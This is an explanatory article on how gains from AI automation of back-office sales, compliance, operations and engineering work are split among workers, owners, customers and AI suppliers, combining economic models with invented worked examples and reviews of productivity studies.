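# Does AI automation of back-office work shift productivity gains from workers to owners?

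## What would it mean for the gains to go to owners instead of workers?

Back-office work is the office work that keeps a company running but that customers rarely see: processing, checking, reporting, support and internal software. Banks often put compliance in a separate "middle office", and many definitions leave out sales, but in its broad sense the term includes both compliance and sales support. A sales-support clerk enters a signed order into the company's system and draws up the contract. A compliance analyst checks a new customer's name against a sanctions list. An operations worker matches each supplier's invoice to the purchase order before the company pays it. A back-office engineer repairs the internal program that produces the monthly accounts. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks alone held about 1.53 million US jobs in 2025, at a median pay of $50,670, according to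 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*.

Companies now give part of this work to AI, often to language models, which are programs that read and write text. When this succeeds, it brings a productivity gain, meaning more output from the same hours of work or the same output from fewer hours. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that higher productivity does not automatically bring higher wages, shorter hours or safer jobs, and that much depends on whether AI assists or replaces people at particular tasks and on who owns the system and its data. Public debate is often blunter, as in the Axios headline *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). "Capital" here means owners, which includes everyone with a claim on a company's profit, whether through shares, private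 ownership or a pension fund, so a clerk with a pension is also an owner in a small way.

### Where a saved dollar can go

Suppose AI saves a company one dollar of wages. The remaining workers can receive it as higher pay or as shorter hours for the same pay, owners can receive it as profit, and customers can receive it as lower prices. The AI supplier takes some of it in fees, and the tax authority takes part of whatever becomes taxable income. The fraction that reaches a group is the pass-through to that group, so if 40 cents go into lower prices, pass-through to customers is 40%. Workers who lose their jobs receive none of the dollar, which came from their lost pay.

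Behind the list stands a piece of accounting. Lieberman, Garcia-Castro and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Measuring Value Creation and Appropriation in Firms*, start from the fact that a company's revenue must equal everything it pays out:

pY = wL + rK + mM

Here p is the price of the product and Y the amount sold; w is the wage and L the number of employees; r is the return on capital and K the amount of capital; m is the price of purchased inputs and M their quantity. Taxes come out of the return on capital. Comparing one year with the next and rearranging gives

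ΔY/Y − sL(ΔL/L) − sK(ΔK/K) − sM(ΔM/M) = sL(Δw/w) + sK(Δr/r) + sM(Δm/m) − Δp/p

where Δ means "change in" and sL, sK and sM are the fractions of revenue that go to employees, capital and suppliers. The left side is the gain: growth in output beyond the growth in inputs. The right side is its distribution, through higher wages, higher returns, higher supplier prices or lower prices for customers.

Money can move between groups on the right side of this equation even when the left side is zero. For example, a pay cut for the same work raises profit without raising productivity, so a rise in profit doesn't prove that AI made anything more efficient. The equation also counts a dismissed clerk only on the left, as a saving of labour. The wage term on the right covers only people who are still employed, so this method can record a gain to employees in a year when a fifth of them lost their jobs.

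The method does not always show owners gaining most when it is applied to historical data. For seven large US airlines between 1980 and 2010, Lieberman and colleagues found that 83% of the gain went to customers, 7% to employees and less than 1% to capital, with the rest going to suppliers. Deregulation had left the airlines with too many seats and fierce price competition. *Generation and Distribution of Total Factor Productivity Gains in US Industries* (Boussemart, Leleu and Mensah, 2014) applied a closely related method, surplus accounting, to 63 US industries from 1987 to 2011. Employees received 51% of the surplus, company profitability 38% and suppliers 11.5%, while customers as a whole lost because the prices they paid rose significantly faster than general inflation. A later version of the work, summarised by the French business school IÉSEG in *Who profits from productivity gains?*,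 has nearly the same overall split, but in car-making 94% went to customers.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because customers can gain in one industry and still lose across the economy as a whole. Among the 63 industries, those with fast productivity growth mainly benefited customers and companies, through lower prices and higher profits, while those with slow or falling productivity hurt customers through large price increases. Boussemart and colleagues add that top earners took essentially all of the employees' 51%, and that employees' pay in an industry did not depend on that industry's productivity gains.

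### A hundred clerks

In this invented example, a company employs 100 clerks at $80,000 each a year including benefits, or $8.0m in total. (The $80,000 is realistic. Bookkeepers' median pay of $50,670 comes to about $74,000 with benefits added in the proportion that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reported for civilian workers in June 2026.) The company buys an AI system that lets 80 clerks do the work of 100.

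Payroll falls by $1.6m and the AI contract costs $0.4m, which leaves $1.2m. A 5% raise for the 80 clerks takes $0.32m, and price cuts take another $0.30m. The remaining $0.58m is profit before tax. If the tax rate on profit were 25%, the tax authority would collect $0.145m and the owners would keep $0.435m.

A pass-through figure means little unless the reader knows which total it is a share of. Before tax, the owners' part is 48% of the $1.2m but only 36% of the $1.6m that left the payroll. Pass-through to the remaining clerks is 27% of the $1.2m, or 20% of the $1.6m.

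The company could also have given the clerks time instead of money. The same $0.32m would pay for four more clerks at the old salary, so 84 people could share the work of 80, each working about 38 hours a week, down from 40.

Either way, workers as a group now receive $6.72m from this company, down from $8.0m. Even if the clerks who stayed had taken the entire $1.2m, payroll would have come to only $7.6m, because the AI supplier's fee comes out of the same money and the company is selling no more than before. The original hundred people will together be better off than before only if the twenty who left find jobs that pay more than $64,000 on average, including benefits, and will be worse off if those twenty find lower-paying jobs or none.

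The division of the $1.6m depends on the assumptions. Rival companies could buy the same AI system, and competition could then raise the price cuts to $0.80m. Prices could instead stay where they were in the first case, while the AI supplier works out what its product is worth and charges $0.9m. Or the clerks could bargain for 10%.

| Invented figures, $m a year | First case | Stronger competition | Costlier AI | 10% raise |
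|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplier | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Remaining clerks | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Customers | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Profit before tax | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Total payroll saving | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The first three columns cannot be told apart from the clerks' pay slips. In the second and third, a researcher looking only at profits would conclude that AI had almost no effect, even though it cut the same twenty jobs as in the first.

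### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reported record US profit margins, a record-low labour share, and pay that was flat or slightly down after inflation. These figures bear on three different claims: that owners receive most of the new gain, that the labour share falls, and that workers are worse off in absolute terms. Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The figures are also not specific to AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon and the source of much of the article's analysis, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind them largely predate the AI boom.

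**Owners receive most of the new gain.** Testing this claim requires an account like the table above, filled in with real numbers, that compares changes in pay, prices, supplier fees and profit at companies that adopted AI with those at similar companies that did not. A high profit margin is not enough evidence, since profit may have been high already or have risen for another reason. Few companies publish the prices and quantities needed for such an account.

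**The labour share falls.** The labour share is the percentage of the income from production that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Owners can take most of a gain without lowering the labour share. For example, suppose a company earns $10m after paying its suppliers, and workers receive $4m of it. If that income rises by $1m, with $0.55m going to owners and $0.45m to workers, the labour share rises from 40% to about 40.5%. It falls only when workers get a smaller percentage of the added income than they got of the original income. In the official US figures, workers get more than half of income, so a gain that goes mostly to owners will lower the share.

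The opposite combination can also occur. Suppose that before buying the AI, the clerks' company earned $12m after paying suppliers, with $8.0m going to the clerks and $4.0m to the owners. Afterwards it earns $11.3m, because it has cut prices and now pays an AI supplier. The clerks receive $6.72m and the owners $4.58m. The labour share has dropped from 67% to 59%, although the owners took slightly less than half of the $1.2m.

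The evidence for this claim comes from national and industry accounts, which have limits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* explains that the labour share includes benefits, which many other measures leave out, but that it also counts a chief executive's salary as labour income, just like a clerk's. A shift of pay from clerks to executives would therefore leave the labour share unchanged.

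Owners don't receive all the income outside the labour share. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis by DiSalvo and York for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, breaks down each dollar of US gross income in the second quarter of 2026. Employees received 50.4 cents. After-tax profits, interest and rent together came to nearly 17 cents. Proprietors and partnerships received 6.7 cents, which mixes pay for work with return on investment. Most of the rest was tax or depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software. Depreciation matters here because AI runs on expensive machines. A company that spends money on servers instead of salaries lowers the labour share, even if the servers wear out so fast that its owners gain nothing.

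**A falling labour share does not imply that workers are worse off in absolute terms.** In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) write the average wage as the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60% to 57% while output per worker rises from $100,000 to $110,000, average pay rises from $60,000 to $62,700. They estimate that a fall in the US labour share contributed about 16% of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced workers' share raised output by more than enough to compensate. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI also raises wages while the labour share falls, because output grows faster than pay.

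Autor and Kausik's result depends on their assumption of a competitive economy in which new technology or investment changes the labour share. If companies instead lower it by using market power, they expect wages to fall directly, with no rise in output to make up for it. So the same drop in the labour share can be good or bad for average pay, depending on what caused it.

Recent US figures fit the milder combination, since average real pay rose, but by less than output per hour. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), real hourly pay in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.0% higher than a year earlier and productivity was 2.1% higher, while the labour share was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Some of the gap between the two growth rates can also come from the different price indexes used for pay and output. The choice of period also makes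 a large difference. In the second quarter alone, real hourly pay fell at an annual rate of 1.9%, and the Bureau had first estimated the fall at 3.3%.

Workers can also lose when owners gain nothing, so their losses may not show up as higher shareholder returns. Across the seven airlines that Lieberman and colleagues studied, employees lost the equivalent of 4.8% of revenue on average in the 1980s and the providers of capital lost 4.9%, while customers gained 18%.

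Average pay is weak evidence of whether workers are worse off, because it leaves out the people who no longer have the job. At the invented company, it rises from $80,000 to $84,000, but it no longer counts the twenty clerks who left. Testing the claim requires records that follow the same people for several years, through dismissal and into whatever work they find next, with their earnings adjusted for prices. The price adjustment matters because workers are also customers, and cheaper goods and services may make up for some of their lost pay.

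## How can automation raise output without raising pay?

Average pay is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it does not change when the labour share falls as fast as output per worker grows. Economists often explain such a fall with the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Restrepo sets out in full in *Automation* (2023).

The model treats production as a list of tasks. To complete a sale, for example, a company must enter the order, check the customer, draft the contract and send the invoice. The company gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and within one narrow task the two are perfect substitutes. Automation means a machine can now do a task that only people could do before. A faster server for a task that servers already do is also progress, but it takes no task away from workers, and in the model it can raise all workers'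 wages equally.

Automation lowers the demand for labour when a machine takes over a task (the displacement effect). It also raises demand when cheaper production lets output grow, which creates more work in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect).

In the simplest version of the model, every task receives the same fraction of total spending, however cheap it becomes. If people do 60 of 100 tasks, they receive 60% of income, and

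average wage = share of tasks done by people × output per worker

Suppose AI takes over three of those 60 tasks. The labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.57, and the average wage rises only if output per worker grows by more than 0.60/0.57 − 1, or about 5.3%. Growth of 10%, as in the earlier example, would raise the wage, but growth of 3% would lower an average wage of $60,000 to $58,710.

Whether output grows that much depends on how much the automation saves. The three tasks account for 3% of all spending, so if AI does them 30% more cheaply, total costs fall by only about 1%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation "so-so" because it replaces people but saves little. A company still has good reason to buy it, since any saving is worth having.

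### Enough machines, or too few

A 1% saving doesn't determine wages by itself, because output also depends on how much new equipment companies can get. Restrepo shows that mean wages rise with productivity in any competitive economy with constant returns to scale and a fully elastic supply of capital. Constant returns to scale means that doubling both workers and machines doubles output. A fully elastic supply of capital means that companies can get as many machines as they want without driving up the price.

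The table applies the simplest version of the model under two opposite assumptions about capital. The AI, the three tasks and the 30% saving are the same in both cases.

| Invented figures | Before AI | No extra capital | Unlimited capital at the old cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| Output per worker | $100,000 | $100,900 | $107,300 |
| Average wage | $60,000 | $57,500 | $61,100 |
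| Return on a unit of capital | 100 | 108 | 100 |

With no extra capital, companies have to take servers from other uses to run the AI. Output hardly grows, wages fall by about 4%, and the owners of the existing machines can charge roughly 8% more for them. For wages not to fall, the AI would have to do the three tasks for about a sixth of what people cost.

With unlimited capital, companies add equipment until output per worker has risen by 7.3%, while wages rise by 1.9%. This increase in equipment and software per worker is called capital deepening. Of the extra $7,300 in output per worker, about $6,100 pays for the added equipment, and owners earn no more on each dollar invested than before.

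Real economies lie somewhere between the two columns. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue in *Uneven Growth* that automation raises the return on wealth, and that this rise can come with stagnant wages. Caselli and Manning (2019) are more optimistic in *Robot Arithmetic*. They find that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers, and that it will raise the average wage if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they seem to have done in the data. In another version of the paper, they add the condition that the technology must not reduce competition between companies.

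The result also depends on how easily one task, or one kind of input, can replace another. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines become more productive as data accumulate. If tasks are strong enough complements, so that more of one is little use without the others, the productivity and displacement effects cancel exactly in the long run and wages stagnate. If tasks can replace one another easily enough, automation stops before it covers every task and wages keep growing. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, wages rise on the assumption that labour and AI are complements, but fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour. These results come from theoretical models, and they differ because the models use different assumptions about substitution, which nobody has yet measured well for AI.

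### Clerks who cannot move, and tasks that are new

Workers whose tasks are automated can lose even when the average wage rises. In Restrepo's account, a group's real wage falls only if its members can't easily move to other tasks and the savings from automation are also small. If invoice clerks can switch to other office jobs for slightly lower pay, they compete with the people already in those jobs. This spreads the loss over many workers, and the gain in productivity can outweigh it for all of them. If the clerks have nowhere to go, they bear most of the loss themselves. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in earlier work, which Restrepo reviews, that automation raised the general level of US wages by about 6% from 1980, in a period when the wages of workers without college degrees stagnated.

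Companies also create new tasks for workers. When a bank's AI starts to flag suspicious payments, somebody may have to investigate cases that nobody looked at before. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises the labour share and the demand for labour. If new tasks brought the labour share in the example back to 0.60, average pay would again grow as fast as output per worker. But new tasks don't necessarily arrive at the same pace as automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

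Restrepo warns against inferring the economy-wide effect of automation from comparisons between companies that adopt it and companies that don't. An adopter that cuts its prices may win so many customers that it needs more clerks than before, while its rivals lose customers and dismiss theirs.

### Why well-paid tasks go first

So far we have assumed that workers earn only what they could earn in their next best job, but many earn more. The difference is called a worker rent. It may come from a union contract, a licensing rule or bargaining, or from an employer who pays extra so that staff work hard and stay. It doesn't include higher pay for scarce skills or for dangerous work.

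In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) add such rents to the task model. Suppose a compliance clerk earns $40.50 an hour and could earn $30 elsewhere, while an AI system can do an hour of the clerk's work for $36. The company buys the system and saves $4.50 an hour, but the clerk loses $10.50. The economy is $6 an hour worse off, because it spends $36 to free up a clerk who produces only $30 in the next job. If the clerk had earned $30, the company wouldn't have bought the system.

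Companies compare the machine with the wage they actually pay, so among tasks that are equally easy to automate they have most reason to choose those with the highest rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting loss rent dissipation. Leaving aside competition between groups of workers, and using the simplest version of the model, their formula for the change in a group's average pay is

Δln w = Δln y − δ − (μA/μ − 1)δ

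where Δln is approximately the percentage change, w is the group's average pay and y is total output. δ is the fraction of the group's work that machines take over. μ is the ratio of pay to what the workers could earn in a job without rents, averaged over all of the group's tasks, and μA is the same ratio for the automated tasks alone. The three terms are the productivity effect, the displacement effect and rent dissipation. If output rises by 3%, machines take over 5% of the group's work, and the ratio in the automated tasks is 20% above the group's average, pay changes by 3 − 5 − 1 = −3%.

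Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016 displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives. Nobody can observe rents directly, so they inferred them from signs such as pay differences between industries for similar workers, the pay that people lose after dismissal, and how rarely people quit. They also found that the largest losses within each demographic group came between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the group's pay, where high-rent jobs would be. If automation had simply reduced demand for the whole group, pay should have fallen about equally at every level.

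They estimate that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3% over those 36 years, and that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain. So companies can save money on each task they automate while the economy as a whole gains very little. These figures come from the era of industrial robots and office software, and AI may save more per task. They also depend on the assumption that rents don't adjust much when a machine becomes available.

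If rents do adjust, workers can lose without any automation. The compliance clerk could keep the job by accepting $36 an hour. The company would save the same $4.50, output would not change, and the whole saving would move from the clerk to the company or its customers.

### Wage-setting power, bargaining and prices

When staff have few other places to work, their employer has the power to set wages, which economists call monopsony power. Suppose a company has 80 clerks at $80,000 each and must offer $80,100 to attract one more. It has to pay everyone the new rate, so the 81st clerk costs it $80,100 plus 80 raises of $100, or $88,100. An AI system that does the same work for $85,000 is cheaper for the company, even though the clerk would have done it for $80,100. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that monopsony therefore encourages too much automation, much as worker rents do.

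Monopsony also keeps pay below the value a worker adds. If the company hires until the last clerk adds as much as he or she costs, that clerk adds $88,100 of value and is paid 9% less. If AI then raises that value by 10% and the gap stays at 9%, pay also rises by 10%, so constant wage-setting power doesn't stop wages from growing. But if AI has also eliminated jobs at other local employers, the gap can widen, and at about 17% the clerk's pay doesn't rise at all.

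Bargaining can have the same result. Suppose a worker adds $100,000 of value and could earn $70,000 elsewhere. If the worker and employer split the $30,000 difference equally, the salary is $85,000. AI then raises the value to $110,000 but makes similar jobs scarcer, so the worker's next best offer falls to $60,000. Half of the difference is now $25,000, so the salary is still $85,000, while the employer's share grows from $15,000 to $25,000.

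Where companies compete hard for both staff and customers, neither owners nor workers can keep the gain from automation for long. A company with a good AI system still pays its clerks the going wage, and once its rivals have the same system, they all have to cut prices. Workers then gain as customers because their wages buy more, which is the main way a productivity gain reaches pay in the task model. But everyone who buys the product benefits, and the clerks in the automated office may gain no more than anyone else.

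### The case that a falling labour share raises pay

Autor and Kausik argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. In their formula for the average wage, output itself depends on the labour share:

w = λ · y(k, λ)

where λ is the labour share, k is capital per hour of work and y is output per hour. For a given k, a lower λ has a direct effect, a smaller slice for workers, and an indirect effect, a change in the output that is being divided. Somewhere there is a labour share at which the wage is highest, and they prove that with constant returns this best share depends only on k. If the actual share is above it, automation that lowers the share will raise wages. If the actual share is below it, the same automation will lower them.

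The argument therefore has a limit. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) points out that in every standard model of automation and growth, the labour share approaches zero if automation goes far enough. Before then, it would fall below any fixed best level, after which wages could rise only if capital per worker also kept growing.

Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above its best level in the United States and eleven other rich countries. They estimate that a 1% fall in the US share raises wages by 2.4%, and on that basis they attribute 16% of US real wage growth to the fall in the labour share. Most of the remaining growth came from capital deepening and general gains in efficiency. In the other eleven countries, the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

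These effects look too large. If labor's share of income falls from 0.60 to 0.57 with no extra capital, the US estimate implies that output per worker rises by about 19% and wages by 13%. In the table above, the same fall without extra capital raised output by 0.9%. For the task model to produce a 19% rise, AI would have to do the three tasks for less than 1% of what people cost.

The discrepancy comes from how Autor and Kausik measure the indirect effect. In the task model, the gain from automating a task depends on the machine's cost relative to the person's, but in their formula it depends on the logarithm of k, the capital per hour of work, which changes with the unit of measurement. In the simplest case, a 1% change in the relative cost of labour and capital changes their relative use by 1% (their US estimate is 0.92%). A 1% rise in the labour share, λ, then changes the wage by (1 −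 λ ln k)%. With a labour share of 0.6 and capital of $200 per hour of work, a 1% fall in the share raises wages by about 2.2% if capital is counted in dollars (k = 200), but lowers them by about 2% if it is counted in thousands of dollars (k = 0.2). This objection doesn't affect the theorem or the general point that automation can raise pay while lowering labour's share, but the 16% figure deserves little weight.

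The result needs perfect competition. With it and constant returns, wages and the ordinary return on capital use up all of a company's revenue, so the labour share can change only through technology or the amount of capital. Market power lets the labour share fall without a change in either. If sellers raise their prices relative to costs until the labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.57, and output per worker stays the same, the average wage falls by 5%. An employer has the same effect when it uses its wage-setting power to push pay further below the value of the work.

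Automation and market power can also act together. In the favourable column of the table, with unlimited capital, AI raised the average wage from $60,000 to $61,100. If companies also faced less competition and kept another two percentage points of income as profit, the labour share would be 0.55 and the average wage about $59,000, even though output per worker would still be up 7.3%.

Evidence from before the AI boom suggests that technology explains at least a large part of the decline in labour's share of income. One study that Restrepo reviews compares 49 US industries between 1987 and 2016. It finds that the increased use of robots, specialised machinery and software, including programs for managing inventory, customers and staff, can explain half of the decline in these industries' labour shares. The relationship held after the researchers accounted for changes in profit margins, the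 growing dominance of large companies and the decline of unions.

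## How much work does AI save in sales, compliance, operations and engineering?

The worked example in the previous section assumed that AI does a task 30% more cheaply than people. Measured gains vary a lot and tend to be smaller in studies that are closer to ordinary work. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials, where people do tasks set by researchers, and 15–30% in field experiments, where people do their normal jobs. Gains were generally lower still in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange. Over 70% of the experiments concerned simple, well-defined tasks, and all used older models than companies can buy now.

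A percentage gain in output per hour saves a smaller percentage of hours. Staff who do 15% more per hour need 13% fewer hours for the same work (1/1.15 is about 0.87), and staff who do 26% more need 21% fewer. The company's net saving is the value of those hours minus what it pays for the AI.

### Sales and customer support

Before AI, a sales-support clerk might write up a salesperson's notes, prepare a quote, check the discount against company rules, draft the contract and enter the order. A language model can now write up the call, fill in the customer's record and draft the documents. A person still agrees the price, approves unusual terms and handles orders that don't fit the standard form. Most of the good measurements come from customer support, a related job where software already records every conversation and how long it took.

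In the best-known of these studies, an early one, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined 5,179 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour, according to *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), a review of research for a US Senate committee. The figure is about 15% in the later published version of the study. Novices and lower-skilled agents gained roughly 34%, while experienced and highly skilled agents gained little. Fewer agents also quit, which saves a company some hiring and training.

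A larger share of the newer evidence is less encouraging. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial that Alibaba ran on its shopping platform Taobao in January and February 2024, with 5,940 customer-service agents who had less than a year in the job. A Taobao customer with a refund problem first deals with a chatbot. If the chatbot fails, a human agent takes over, looks at the order history and searches a library of standard replies. Alibaba gave about half of the agents an assistant that displayed two lines of text, a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution. The agent could send them with one click, edit them or ignore them. Agents still handled every later step, such as contacting the seller or getting a refund approved.

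Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1%. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes, so eliminating that step alone would have shortened the chat by less than 8%. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would have shortened chats by 4.1%.

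Customers gave slightly better ratings when agents had the assistant, but they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the top-rated fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These results probably differ from those of Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's earlier study because the work was different. The agents in that study gave businesses long and complex technical support, where finding the answer is a large part of the job, while Taobao's agents already had standard procedures for short, repetitive requests.

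In both studies AI helped a person do the task, which economists call an augmenting use. The saving can be far larger in an automating use, where AI does the task alone. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared an AI sales agent called Javo with human sales associates on 20 websites that had staffed live chat. Of the visitors who chatted with the AI, 11.26% bought something, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. A conversation with the AI cost 1.8% as much as one with an associate.

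This is a company's study of its own product, and the statistical test ruled out only the possibility that the product did more than 7% worse than the human associates. A website also wouldn't save 98% of its sales payroll if it kept associates on shift for difficult customers. But even if the true saving were much smaller, it would still be well above a 1.1% saving on chat time.

### Compliance

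Banks must look for money laundering and report it. Monitoring software checks payments against a set of rules and raises an alert when, for instance, a customer makes several cash deposits just below the reporting threshold. An analyst then reviews the customer's file and past payments, searches for news about the people involved and decides whether there is an innocent explanation. Usually there is, and the analyst closes the alert with a written note. Otherwise an investigator takes over the case and may send a suspicious-activity report to the authorities.

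Identity checks work in a similar way. A new customer uploads a passport and a photograph of their face, and software compares the two and searches for the name on sanctions lists. Common names produce many false matches, which an analyst clears by comparing dates of birth, addresses and nationalities. When the customer is a company, the analyst also has to find out who ultimately owns it, which can require reading company registers in several countries.

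A language model can collect the files, summarise the payments, compare the personal details, read the registers and draft the note. The analyst still decides whether to close an alert or accept a customer, and the bank remains legally responsible for the decision.

Good field measurements of the time AI saves in compliance are hard to find. Rinehart's list of the main research settings includes customer support, software development, legal analysis, writing and education, but not compliance. A before-and-after figure from a single bank would prove little, because a bank can halve its alerts by loosening a rule. The nearest good evidence comes from legal work, which also consists of reading documents and writing up a judgment. In a randomised trial that Schwarcz and colleagues published in April 2026, 137 law students did six realistic legal tasks, and AI raised their productivity by 50–130%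 in five of them. The trial probably overstates the gain for a compliance department, because the students did set tasks and didn't have to justify closing a case to a regulator.

The main reason to expect smaller savings from AI is that people have to check its output. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success in compliance increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust that output. Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders also worry that bored staff will overlook the mistakes of a system that is usually right. If an AI system recommends closing 1,000 alerts and is right about 980 of them, an analyst who spends five minutes checking each recommendation needs 83 hours to find the 20 mistakes, or about four hours per mistake. Skimming would save time, but the bank might then close alerts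 that needed investigation.

### Operations

Operations departments automated many of their easy cases long before language models. When a supplier's invoice arrives, ordinary software can compare it with the purchase order and the delivery record, and pay it if all three agree. In reconciliation, which means checking that two sets of records match, software pairs each entry in the company's books with a payment of the same amount on the bank statement. Clerks handle the rest, such as an invoice that lacks an order number or charges for twelve boxes when eleven arrived, or a single bank deposit that covers three invoices minus a fee.

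An insurance claim involves more reading. A claims handler records what happened, checks that the policy covers it, asks for missing documents, estimates the cost, looks for signs of fraud and then pays, negotiates or refuses.

AI can now read an invoice in an unfamiliar layout, suggest which three invoices add up to a deposit, or summarise a claim file and draft the letter to the customer. People still contact the supplier about a missing box, approve large payments, settle disputed claims and decide what to do when records contradict each other. The relevant saving is the time AI takes off the cases that older software left to people. A company that compares its AI system with fully manual processing will credit the AI with work that older software was already doing.

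Here too, the available experiments measure general office work instead of the specific tasks. Researchers at the National Bank of Slovakia sorted staff's work into types of task and gave a random group access to AI. Rinehart reports that AI complemented non-routine work especially well when the work depended on judgment and combining information. That is mildly encouraging for the leftover cases, which are the least routine part of operations. But in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, people using AI were 19% less likely to correctly solve a complex management task that the researchers chose because it was beyond the AI's abilities. Clerks who can't tell which exceptions the system handles badly may lose time on them.

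The largest of the office trials covered 7,137 workers at 66 companies. Those who used the AI tool spent 31% less time on email and finished shared documents faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. For a clerk who spends an hour a day on email, a 31% saving is about 19 minutes, or 4% of an eight-hour day.

Banks have frozen hiring in some areas as they introduce AI, according to *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026). The freezes are evidence that managers expect AI to save work in operations, but managers can freeze hiring before anyone has measured a saving.

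### Engineering

To change a program, an engineer finds the relevant code, edits it, tests the change and submits it as a pull request. A colleague normally reviews the pull request before the change becomes part of the program. Early AI assistants suggested the next few lines of code. Current coding agents can take a written request, edit several files, run the tests and open the pull request. The engineer still decides what the program should do, describes it to the agent, checks the result and deals with the consequences if it fails.

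Researchers have studied engineering more than any other kind of office work, but much of the evidence comes from laboratories. Of the 14 studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), seven took place in a laboratory and only three in companies. One early controlled trial found a gain of 55.8% when developers wrote a simple web server. In three randomised field experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company, 4,867 developers completed about 26% more tasks on average when they had an AI assistant. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites increases in weekly pull requests of 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft, compared with 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

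In a small trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, AI instead slowed developers down. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on open-source programs they knew well, and the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents. It gives better evidence of how well developers judge their own speed, because they believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. Participants in the web-server trial instead underestimated their gain, putting it at about 35% when the measured gain was much larger, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). A company that relies on a staff survey could therefore overestimate or underestimate its savings.

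The most informative study of newer tools, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output of colleagues in the same months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled, and the researchers attribute a 46% increase to AI as their main estimate. Most of that increase built up as developers used the tools more, and light users gained nothing.

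The 46% is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with colleagues who had not yet started, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also consider the company unusually favourable to AI, with no spending limits on the tools. Monthly spending on the main tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a rate of about $10,000 a year. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

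Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Internal accounting and payment systems are often old, so the lower figure may be the better estimate for back-office engineering.

Better models don't necessarily lead to more finished work right away. For 19 days in June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to the model Claude Fable 5, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 percentage points lower on a standard coding test. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

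The measure had little room to rise, because developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests, and in a sample Hua checked, developers had merged their own changes 95% of the time. The study also compares two strong models with each other, so it can't show how much work AI saves compared with using no AI. Its result is still evidence against using benchmark scores to forecast a department's savings.

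### Why a department saves less than a task

A department's saving depends on how much of its time goes into the task, how often staff use AI for it, and what happens to the time they save. As a formula,

paid hours saved = s × u × (g − c − r) × k

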